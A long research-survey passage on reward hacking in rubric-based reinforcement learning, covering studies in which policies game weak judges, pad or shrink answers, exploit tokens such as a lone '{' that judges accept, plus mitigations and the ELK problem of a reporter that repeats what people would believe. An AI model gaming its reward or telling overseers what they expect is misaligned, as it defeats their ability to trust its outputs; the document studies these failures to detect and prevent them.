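Held-out judges can expose this problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. In each field, a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) supplied the reward for one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) for another. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics but never supplied the reward.

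Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and most of its mistakes were giving credit wrongly. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 per cent of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also concludes that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting too much. A policy can exploit such errors during training.

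To see whether the policies took it, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test questions in each field every 25 training steps. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

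If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 50 points, and all three panel judges reject criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40 per cent. A credit does not count towards the rate if even one panel judge agrees with the training judge, so the measure is meant to err on the low side.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
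| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise is better evidence of gaming than the level, because even a judge that erred at random would give some undeserved new credits. With the weak judge, the training reward also kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. When trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, they also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

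The results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text puts the loss at a quarter, but the scores it lists give a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Over-optimisation with the weak judge was therefore moderate on this test, and the policy still ended well above its starting point.

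The panel also makes errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two fields. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, some of the 15 to 28 per cent in the table may be disagreement between equally accurate judges rather than gaming.

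Adding judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges amounted to only about two independent votes. A policy can also learn tricks that work on judges it never trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies as small as Llama-3.1-8B, trained against judges that reason before scoring, found patterns that fooled stronger models such as GPT-4.1. So while a falling panel score is good evidence of gaming, the answers may not be improving even when the score rises.

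### How judges come to credit unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected. A language model explained why the training judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into the three families illustrated below.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three items, each with an explanation, and the answer only lists them. |
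| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the recommendation. |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the claim that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the answer says only that pregnancy affects the blood. |

The judges' instructions already told them to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but in almost the same proportions. Narrowing the questions further also helped little. In the experiments the judge graded the whole rubric in one pass, and having it grade the medical criteria one at a time changed its agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

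Better-written criteria might prevent some of these errors. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists "non-atomic" criteria, which bundle several requirements into one, as a defect in medical benchmark rubrics. If such a criterion were split into separate lines, the judge would be less likely to overlook a requirement, and an answer that met half of them would earn half the credit instead of all of it.

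A judge's mistakes, like a reward model's, do harm only if the policy finds them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference solution. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each trick, the researchers multiplied how often the policy produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. A trick that works 90 per cent of the time but appears in one answer in 1,000 earns less reward at first than one that works 60 per cent of the time and appears in one answer in 100.

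Policies exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one they exploited always had the highest product. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right trick in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues also compared two judges on the same starting policies. The more accurate judge was exploited more because it was more easily fooled by the tricks the policies used. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the policies' earlier training data, since the original model almost never produced them. Rubric judges may behave differently, but the comparison is one more reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers.

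Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known faults into rubric judges by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because training then reinforced the two together. Training on medical questions without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1.

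### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which they compute from the policy alone. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they measure how probable the policy makes those same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

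$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with the rubric in view. If the gap stops closing while the training reward keeps rising, the policy is probably pleasing the judge without getting better at meeting the criteria.

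The method relies on the policy following a rubric well when it can see it. In medicine, putting the rubric in the prompt raised the panel's score for the original model from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak judge never achieved a score that high without the rubric in the prompt. The answers that the policy writes with the rubric in view are therefore a steady target for comparison.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no sign that the panel's score had already peaked. However, stopping at the right moment made little difference. Across three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's score, while choosing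 it by the training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent.

The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training. By then, judges that did not see the rubric rated the trained policy worse than the original model.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

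Mahmoud and colleagues showed this by giving the panel pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the policy trained with the strong judge and one from the model before training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric. The same three models judged both times, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal. Without the rubric, their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were as follows.

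| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, and the policy met more of the criteria that required something to be present (42.5 per cent, up from 27.6). Those criteria dominated the rubrics, while criteria for which the judge had to check whether statements were true carried only 3.6 per cent of the weight, so adding another fact usually raised the score even if the fact might be wrong. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer can be bloated, misleading or subtly false.

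The comparison has a weakness, because the judges without a rubric were still told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. They also rated conciseness, as one of five qualities, before giving an overall score. The instructions therefore targeted the faults that the trained policy had developed, which probably enlarged the margin, although they don't explain away the drop in factual correctness. On HealthBench's own questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers trained each policy only once and did not test whether rubrics that gave errors more weight would have prevented the decline.

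A better judge helped here too. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the answers without a rubric, training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating in medicine by 2.26 points, and training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Judging errors seem to account for more than half of the decline, but the rest remains even with a judge that applies the rubric about as well as current models can.

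Several proposals try to close the remaining gap by changing the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step.

### Checking the wording but not the content

Even when the checker is almost never wrong, a policy can get full marks without doing the task if the criteria don't measure whether it did. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in an October 2026 experiment that trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on IFTrain, a public training set. IFTrain's constraints concern only the wording or format of an answer, such as how often a word may appear, and a program checks them instead of a judge. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum,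 and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was down to 18. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The policy answered "China" and received full marks.

Answers became too long under the medical rubrics and too short under these constraints because, in both cases, the policy neglected whatever the criteria did not reward. A response-length penalty might have restrained the medical policy, but it would have made this one worse.

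Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative, LIFT-Train, in which the policy drafts a document from an outline. Its tasks constrain wording too, but most also specify what particular sections must cover, and a language model judges whether they do. The median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words throughout training. No answer of fewer than 30 words scored 0.8 or more, whereas by the end of the IFTrain run 38 per cent of answers were that short and scored that high.

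The benefits outside the training task were small. On two independent instruction-following tests, the policy trained on LIFT-Train gained 0.9 and 0.3 points, while the policy trained on IFTrain lost 1.8 and 0.8. The two datasets also differ in topics and format, though a version of LIFT-Train with prompts closer to IFTrain's did not cause length to collapse either. IFTrain's developers had noticed the problem and proposed adding a reward model's rating of overall quality, which the reward in this run did not include.

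Scoring criteria about content also requires a judge again, and that judge can be wrong. Goldstein and colleagues asked people to label whether a model's text met a criterion in 305 cases, and the annotators accepted 227. Their judge, Gemma-4-31B, accepted 292 when it saw the whole document, including 68 of the 78 people had rejected. Showing it only the passage the criterion applied to helped more than switching to a different judge model usually did, but the judge still accepted 45 of those 78.

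## How should scores on separate criteria be combined?

Most rubric rewards add up the points for each criterion, so an answer that misses the most important requirement can make up the lost points by meeting several easy ones. Developers can limit this by grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. In the main experiment on this, grouping undid a little over a third of the damage, but the trained policy still gave less appropriate medical answers than the model it started from. Other fixes strengthen the rubric before training, add penalties during training, or remove the part of the reward that was gamed afterwards. All of them require a person or a model to have identified the failure.

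### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has six criteria of equal weight. Three concern urgency, and the critical one is that the answer tells the user to go to hospital now. The other three concern general advice. Answer A meets all three urgency criteria and none of the others. Answer B meets two in each group but never mentions the hospital.

| | Urgency criteria met | Advice criteria met | Sum of all six | All-or-nothing groups |
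|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 2 of 3 (misses the critical one) | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

B scores higher under the sum, but A scores higher if each group counts for half the reward and earns nothing unless it is complete. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this fault in the sum "compensation". A policy in training is likely to learn to exploit it, because criteria of equal weight earn the same points however hard they are to meet. A correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, whereas a reminder to drink fluids takes almost none.

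### A policy that scored higher and answered worse

In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether compensation does harm. The study trained Qwen3 policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, running each set-up three times. A language model checked every criterion, and the reward was the usual weighted sum.

A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the policies on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for instance by making an emergency referral clear and easy to find.

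Training raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a repeat of the experiment that tracked appropriateness during training, most of the decline had happened by step 50 of 300.

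The incentive was detectable before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are indistinguishable from noise. A policy could therefore drop the key recommendation, mention one more medical term and still earn a higher reward.

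Several other explanations were possible, and the researchers tested them by changing one thing at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
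| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Length explained little of the decline in appropriateness, since answers 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate. The response-length penalty used in all these runs, which began at 4,096 tokens in the standard set-up, did not prevent the decline. The larger KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, so the policy learned little. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not make the real policy's answers more appropriate, although it would put answer A ahead in the example above (0.63 to 0.50). The training data were not the cause either, since a model that imitated example answers from the same collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model.

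The choice of judge affected the size of the decline but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout, with 33.7 for the untrained model and 14.4 for the policy trained on the sum. When the judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 per cent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 per cent. No clinicians graded these answers, but on an older set that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

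### Giving credit only for complete groups

The proposed repair, ProRubric, divides the criteria into groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes something to avoid, complying means not doing it. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

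The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds, and the group then earns the combined weight of its members.

Grouping changes what the policy gains from getting better at one criterion. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

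In the six-criterion example, suppose the policy meets the two easy urgency criteria 90 per cent of the time and the critical one 30 per cent of the time. Under the sum, the derivative is 1/6, or 0.17, for all three. Under grouping, it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.41, for the critical criterion and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.14, for each easy one. Grouping therefore makes a small improvement on the critical criterion worth three times as much as the same improvement on an easy one.

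In ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict on each group of criteria instead of multiplying verdicts. Before training begins, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description for the judge to read.

Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that removes all credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care. No criterion in the original checklist forbids these faults. When scores are summed, an answer can offset a deduction by adding more material, but nothing else in the group can restore credit lost to a failure clause. In the editing test, adding a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points.

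The researchers compared ProRubric with several other ways of combining the same medical criteria.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
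| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered most of ProRubric's improvement. The failure clauses added about two points, no more than the variation between training runs. Partial credit worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give a single rating from 1 to 10. The researchers therefore do not claim that strict grouping is the best rule. The improvement seems to come from no longer giving each criterion its own fixed weight. This fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that one overall rating generally worked better than adding up separate verdicts.

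Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on what their rubrics left out, and another part of the experiment also supports that explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, appropriateness rose to 43.1. The new criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria, so the test was an easy one, but both the missing criterion and the sum evidently contributed to the decline.

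### What grouping leaves unsolved

The repaired policy's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The larger model shows the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. Judges given no rubric disagreed about whether the smaller ProRubric policy was better than the untrained model. Among the pairs each judge decided, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy in about two-thirds, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in four-fifths.

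One reason for the shortfall is that the reward still adds up the groups, so a good result in one can offset a failure in another. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the group about recognising an emergency, which has a weight of 59, can still score 174/233, or 0.75. Adding material also still raises the reward, and the ProRubric policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's average.

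Putting all the criteria into one group prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another, but it makes the reward sparse. The training algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the eight. With a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of these sets, so the policy had nothing to learn from them. That probably explains the lower coverage in the table.

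Adding a moderate KL penalty is more promising. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the policy trained on the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty. The penalty removed about half of ProRubric's gain in coverage, but also most of its loss in appropriateness.

Grouping is also a poor fit for some tasks. On a test of scholarly questions, where breadth is the aim, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the ordinary sum's 62.9. In creative writing, training on the sum improved appropriateness, so there was no collapse to fix. The researchers could not explain this improvement.

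### Strict rules and noisy judges

Some developers go further and let one failure cancel the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *CARE* (2026) does the same if an answer violates any of a set of criteria written to block gaming. High scores on other criteria cannot compensate for these failures, but one mistaken verdict can cancel the reward for a good answer. If a rubric has eight such criteria and the judge wrongly fails each of them 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a faultless answer scores zero about a third of the time.

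Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that strictness can indeed backfire. Their rubrics record which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence well, for example, depends on the facts being right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with three rules and tested it on 500 HealthBench questions. An ordinary sum scored 56.7, and a strict rule that cancelled the dependent credit whenever the prerequisite failed scored 54.6. A softer rule scored 62.9. It computes the adjusted credit $\hat{q}_i$ from the judge's score $p_i$ as

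$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ fails. Suppose the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 but gives the facts only a 50 per cent chance of being right. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the credit for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54. A doubtful verdict thus reduces the credit without cancelling it. The ranking of the three rules was the same on tests of writing and legal work and with a second model. However, these are benchmark scores of the kind that rose in the ProRubric experiment while appropriateness fell, so they don't show which rule best prevents gaming.

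A sum has another weakness when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no. A common graded score is the judge's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no", and meeting some criteria raises this score much more than meeting others. Suppose meeting one criterion typically raises its score by 30 points and meeting either of two others raises theirs by 10. An answer that meets only the first then beats one that meets only the other two, even though all three have equal weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured these increases for one judge and found a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

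Rescaling every criterion to the same spread reduced the share of answer sets that the judge's scores ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because stretching a narrow scale also magnifies its noise. Yes-or-no verdicts ranked only 31.4 per cent of sets correctly because they produced so many ties. Fan and colleagues had more success with clipping, which limits how much any single criterion can separate two answers.

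*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the method of combination made little difference. With the criteria and verdicts fixed, changing the weights and the hierarchy moved accuracy at picking the better of two answers by less than two percentage points. But the paper tested weighted averages rather than all-or-nothing groups. It also used answers that were fixed in advance, whereas letting high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others does the most harm when a policy can search for answers that exploit it.

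### Attacking the rubric before training

Grouping can only combine the requirements a rubric contains. RubricArmor looks for missing or vague requirements before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

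To find gaps in a rubric, one language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still in place. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

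With rubrics hardened in this way, accuracy at picking the better of two answers averaged 77.1 per cent over nine tests, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacking model write actual bad answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

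Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with these rubrics, and their own rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The advantage ranged from substantial to negligible. For the smallest policy, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6 per cent before training to 24.3 after, compared with 22.8 for the best rival. For the newest policy, it rose from 40.0 to 42.4, compared with 42.2 for the best rival. These results show that training with their rubrics produced better policies, but they are only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers did not track whether reward and quality diverged during training.

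RubricArmor doesn't address compensation. It weights every criterion equally and adds up the results, and an attack succeeds only if the bad answer gets full marks. Answer B in the earlier example scores 0.67, so it wouldn't trigger a repair. The method also depends on which attacks the attacking model can generate and which defects the quality judge can detect.

### Adding penalties as new gaming appears

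Dynalize, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced in October 2026, doesn't need to predict how a policy will game its reward. It starts from an ordinary reward model and subtracts points for bad habits as they appear:

$$\text{training reward} = r(x,y) - 0.5\, n_t(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $n_t(x,y)$ is the number of habits on the penalty list at training step $t$ that a judge finds in the answer. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores. It looks for faults in the answers that the reward model favours and can add one penalty to the list. A penalty lapses when the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

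Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. For counselling, the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the outside test was a set of simulated conversations rated from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the outside test was a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Final score |
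|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The final scores with penalties are higher than the best scores without them, so stopping the runs without penalties at their peak would not have done as well. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling test, but two other judges found a similar advantage.

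Without penalties, the counselling policy learned to open about 60 per cent of its replies with "Okay", and the writing policy used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. The method found 20 habits to penalise in counselling and 15 in writing, ranging from filler phrases to asking several questions in one reply.

Because the penalties are part of a sum, a habit still increases the total whenever it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. Some habits did persist, and by the end of training, counselling replies trained with penalties showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The method also cannot prevent a habit from forming, because it reacts to what the policy has already written.

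### Removing the gamed part of a reward

IR3, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, published in February 2026, starts after training has finished. It needs only samples from the model before and after training, not the original reward model. Under a KL penalty, an answer's reward determines how much more likely training should make it, so the calculation also works in reverse:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

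Answers that training made much more likely must have earned a high reward. To estimate this reward, the researchers train a network to pick out one answer from the trained model when it is mixed with four from the original. In tests where they knew the true reward model, the rank correlation between its scores and the estimates was 0.81 to 0.89.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the reconstructed reward into many small features, each of which adds or subtracts points. The researchers run a set of known gamed answers through it and flag any feature that adds at least two standard deviations more points than it normally does. The flagged features make up the gamed component of the reward, and the rest the clean component.

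Developers can then retrain the policy on the clean component alone, or also subtract points for the gamed one. They can also cap the gamed component, or fine-tune the policy on its own answers that score well without that component. Subtraction worked best in a test with a gold reward model, where it narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41. Using the clean component alone left a gap of 0.62, and a response-length penalty left 1.32. In a test on excessive caution, subtraction cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent without making the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

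The split works only if gaming and real quality depend on different features. That may not be true of sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not subtract it from reward models without causing other damage. IR3 also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the gaming it is meant to remove, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

Once the known kinds of gaming stop working, policies may well turn to kinds that nobody has noticed. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons in which an answer without the habits they had found in counselling beat an answer with them. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely rose, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A new policy trained against it again improved and then declined on the outside test while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it exploited were new.

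## Can correct feedback alone produce an honest evaluator?

Correct feedback does not guarantee an honest evaluator. People can give reliable feedback only on cases they can judge, and on those cases an evaluator that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what people would believe. Their answers differ only on cases nobody can check. Most of the fixes in the earlier sections depended on someone noticing a failure, such as a padded answer or a missing criterion, so they help little here. In experiments, trained models have sometimes avoided copying the errors in their feedback, but no method has achieved this reliably.

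### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and mechanisms for a person to work out how to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A learned evaluator rates the forecast video. The system searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose video is rated highest.

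A search this wide may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. The video then looks perfect and gets the highest score, just as human raters approved of the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Extra cameras help until the search finds a plan that makes their footage look right too.

But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second learned evaluator that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They call the task of training an honest reporter "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), because the predictor contains information that the video doesn't show. With an honest reporter, people could reject a bad plan just by learning that the diamond was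 gone, even if they didn't understand how the plan worked.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering is easy to see. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. Developers then hope that the reporter will stay honest about plans that people can't follow.

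This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

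| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

A careful developer would leave the perfect fake out of the training data, because nobody watching the video could label it correctly. All the remaining labels are right, but the two reporters give identical answers on those cases, so they get identical scores. Including the fake would be worse, because its incorrect label would reward the human simulator.

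### Why mistakes in the labels favour the simulator

Suppose people label 10,000 scenes, and ten of the scenes fool them. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the ten wrong ones. The direct translator gives the true answer in those ten scenes, so it matches only 9,990 labels. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator.

Only systematic errors have this effect, such as those people predictably make when shown a good fake. If a labeller occasionally clicks the wrong button at random, neither reporter can predict the mistake, so both lose the same number of points.

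Christiano and colleagues still think labelling errors are the easier part of the problem to solve. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that training doesn't reward the reporter for copying people's arbitrary habits. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong. Developers could also look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in doubtful cases, and recheck or discard them.

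The more data training needs, the lower the error rate it can tolerate. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do little harm. If it takes a billion, the error rate would need to be about one in a billion. Even with no errors, though, the honest reporter only does as well in training as the other one.

### Looking for labels that break the tie

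If someone else knew what had really happened in scenes that fool an observer, they could label those scenes correctly, and the labels could be used to tell the two reporters apart. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of getting such labels and find a counterexample to each.

One way to get correct feedback is to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator supplies the correct label, so a reporter that imitates the observer loses points. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets full marks. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors that no human understands.

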